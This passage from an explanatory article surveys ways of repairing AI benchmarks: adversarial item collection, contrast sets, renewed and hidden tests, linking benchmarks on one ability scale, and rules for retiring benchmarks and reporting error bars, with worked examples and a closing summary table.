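*Dynabench* turned the method into a public website with four language tasks, where annotators look for examples that fool a model but not another person. *Dynatask* later let anyone add a task by writing a short configuration file. When models score well on one round, the organisers can collect another, so the benchmark need not stay saturated. But each round has new items aimed at a different model, so a score of 50% in round 3 may be better than 70% in round 1.

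Bowman and Dahl see a role for adversarial competitions alongside ordinary benchmarks. Organisers would measure how hard it is for people to find valid items that fool each of several models. Because people would try to fool every model separately, no model would be penalised for being the only target.

### Contrast sets

Contrast sets also use human-written items, but the writers don't try to fool a model. For *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020), researchers made small changes to existing test items, usually changing the right answer. For example, they rewrote a negative film review as a positive one, keeping most of its words. When the answer changes, clues left over from the original point to the wrong answer, much as in Niven and Kao's balanced argument test.

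They did this for ten datasets. The table gives results for five, each with one of the best models of the time. The last column gives the share of sets in which the model got the original and every edited version right. For DROP and Quoref, the first two columns use F1, which gives credit for partly correct answers.

| Dataset | Original test | Edited items | Whole set right |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb (film reviews) | 93.8% | 84.2% | 77.8% |
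| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 86.1% | 71.1% | 59.0% |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 79.9% | 54.2% | 39.0% |
| NLVR2 (statements about two pictures) | 76.4% | 61.1% | 30.1% |
| Quoref (who or what a text refers to) | 70.5% | 55.4% | 29.9% |

On IMDb, the model misclassified 6.2% of the original reviews and 15.8% of the edited ones. If the first figure also holds for the reviews that the researchers edited, at most 22% of the pairs can contain an error. About 22% did, so the model almost never got both reviews in a pair wrong. The two reviews have opposite correct labels, so getting only one right means giving both the same label. Nearly all the model's errors therefore came from not changing its answer after the edit.

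To check whether the edited items were just harder, Gardner and colleagues answered some from four of the datasets themselves. Their accuracy fell by 0.4 points on IMDb, 1.2 on a dataset of arguments and 3.0 on one that requires applying a described cause to a new situation. On Quoref it fell by 6.8 points, compared with the model's 15.1, so greater difficulty may explain much of the model's drop there. The human testers were also experts who knew the purpose of the exercise.

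Contrast sets are fairly quick to build. Most edits took one to three minutes, or about 17 to 50 hours for 1,000 items, though edits for a grammar task took 15 minutes each. Their main limitation is that they cover only the changes someone thought of, so a model that passes might still fail on other edits, although a failure does show that it lacks something the task requires. Gardner and colleagues recommend building the sets before a dataset's release, so that the weaknesses of existing models don't influence the choice of edits.

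### Renewed tests

Updating a test with new problems addresses contamination. LiveBench periodically replaces some of its questions. LiveCodeBench collects problems from programming contests and records when each appeared, so an evaluator can limit a test to problems published after the model's training data ends. Anthropic used bug-hunting in Firefox as a test in 2026, and the set of bugs left to find changes as Mozilla fixes them.

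Fresh items reduce the chance that a model has seen the answers, but they don't remove artefacts. Gardner and colleagues point out that new data collected in the same way will have similar biases. Fresh items may also fail to separate the best models, as on LiveBench, where the top scores are nearly tied.

Renewal also makes comparisons over time harder. If an old model scored 70% on the January questions and a new one scores 74% on the July questions, the higher score could be due to easier questions. To check, an evaluator can retest the old model, if its developer still offers it, or keep some questions in both editions. Retesting costs money, and the repeated questions may leak.

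When a benchmark uses dated problems, it scores each model only on those published after the model's training data ends. The newest models have the fewest eligible problems, so scores are least precise for the models that people most want to compare.

### Hidden test sets

Keeping the answers secret stops developers from training on them, accidentally or deliberately, but it can't stop a model from learning artefacts if the public training items come from the same collection as the test items. SuperGLUE's test answers were private, and the benchmark still saturated in about a year. The few private test sets in Akhtar and colleagues' study showed no clear advantage.

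Secrecy is also incomplete when an evaluator has to send the questions to a company's servers to test its model. Even if the questions stay secret, a developer who sees the scores can submit many versions of a model and choose the one with the highest score, which may be partly due to luck. Suppose a developer submits 20 equally good versions to a hidden test of 500 items, and each would score 80% on average. The standard error is 1.8 points, so the best of 20 independent results would be about 3.3 points too high. The effect is smaller in practice because versions of a model make many of the same errors, and organisers can limit submissions.

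Wrong answer keys may remain longer in a hidden test because fewer people can check them. Most of FrontierMath's problems are private, and many of their errors remained until Epoch AI's review in 2026. A test owner could publish a small random sample of items so that outsiders can estimate how many items in the whole test are faulty, then replace the published ones.

Control over the results also gives a benchmark's owners some influence over researchers. SuperGLUE's owners required researchers to run a gender-bias test before they could see their other scores, but according to Bowman and Dahl, most papers left the bias result out.

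### Linking tests on one scale

When a test saturates and researchers move to a harder one, the old and new scores can't be compared directly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to connect them, which underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method applies the idea of item response theory to whole benchmarks. It estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark from a statistical fit to all the available scores. The models don't all have to be tested on the same benchmarks, as long as there is enough overlap.

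In a small example, model A took only the old test, model C took only the new one, and model B took both.

| Model | Old test | New test | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | not tested | 0 |
| B | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| C | not tested | 73% | 4 |

If both tests have a discrimination of 1, ability minus difficulty is ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)) for a score *s*. With the old test's difficulty set to 0, A's 50% gives it an ability of 0, and B's 88% gives it an ability of 2. B's 27% on the new test puts B about 1 below that test's difficulty, which must therefore be 3. C's 73% puts C about 1 above that difficulty, at 4. A and C never took the same test, but by these estimates C is 4 units ahead of A and would score about 98% on the old test.

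The index's zero and unit size are arbitrary. *Frontier Lag* (2026), which uses the index to audit how academic papers represent AI capability, explains that Epoch AI sets them by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. If A and C were those two models, B would be at 140.

The example also shows why the harder test is necessary. If C took the old test, its estimated ability would be 3.5 with a score of 97% and 4.6 with a score of 99%. On the new test, the same two-point difference, from 72% to 74%, changes the estimate by only 0.1. The saturated test is still useful for estimating A's ability.

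All of this assumes that scores depend mainly on one ability. Suppose the new test is about programming, and B scored 50% instead of 27% because its developer had trained it heavily on code. The calculation would then lower the new test's difficulty to 2 and C's ability to 3, although C's score had not changed. With many overlapping models, such errors partly cancel out, unless most developers specialise in the same area.

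The Epoch index draws on tests of coding, mathematics, agentic tasks, knowledge and writing. Desai and colleagues' results suggest that treating performance as a single ability is a fair approximation for reasoning and knowledge but would be a poor one for safety.

*Frontier Lag* repeated part of its analysis with a rival index from Artificial Analysis, which was available for 55% of its 18,574 papers. The effects in its first two hypotheses kept the same sign, which is mildly reassuring but a weak check on the size of the gaps between models. Both indices also combine benchmark scores, so contamination or wrong answer keys could affect both.

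### Retirement and error bars

*BetterBench* (Reuel et al.) includes a checklist of good practice and treats retirement as the last stage of a benchmark's life. But owners and developers mostly decide case by case whether to retire one, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified and Epoch AI did with FrontierMath Tier 4.

A retirement rule set in advance would make it harder to drop a test because its results had become embarrassing. For example, a benchmark's owner could promise to retire it once it meets Akhtar and colleagues' definition of saturation. The owner should also run the old and new tests on the same models for a while, since the linking method needs models that, like B, have taken both tests. For a rule-out test, retirement should come earlier, when harmless models begin to pass.

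Reporting uncertainty keeps readers from mistaking noise for progress, though it doesn't fix faulty benchmark items. Most of the benchmarks that Reuel and colleagues assessed in 2024 didn't do this. Later practice is uneven, with METR reporting confidence intervals and OpenAI using uncorrected significance tests.

Narrower error bars require more items, and good items are expensive. Bowman and Dahl estimate that 500,000 simple inference items, each labelled by ten people, would cost more than $1 million. They also say that detecting a rise from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many items as detecting one from 80% to 81%. The formula for independent scores gives a factor of only about 12, because scores near 100% vary less. Even at that factor, a test that needs 5,000 items to detect the one-point rise would need about 60,000 to detect the 0.1-point rise. Writing harder questions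 may well be cheaper.

| Repair | Fault addressed | Evidence | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial filtering | Artefacts, low difficulty | Lowers all models' scores; helps as training data | Misses clues its classifier can't see; penalises the filtering model |
| Items written to fool a model | Artefacts, saturation | Models become harder to fool | ANLI hypotheses still contain clues; rounds are not comparable |
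| Contrast sets | Artefacts | Models lose 5 to 26 points, people far less on most sets checked | Covers only the edits someone thought of |
| Renewed tests | Contamination | Fresh items limit memorised answers | Old and new scores are hard to compare |
| Hidden tests | Contamination | SuperGLUE still saturated quickly | Wrong keys are harder to find |
| Linked scale | Lost comparability after saturation | Places models that share no test | Assumes one main ability |
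| Retirement rules and error bars | Misread scores | Uptake is uneven | The items themselves stay the same |
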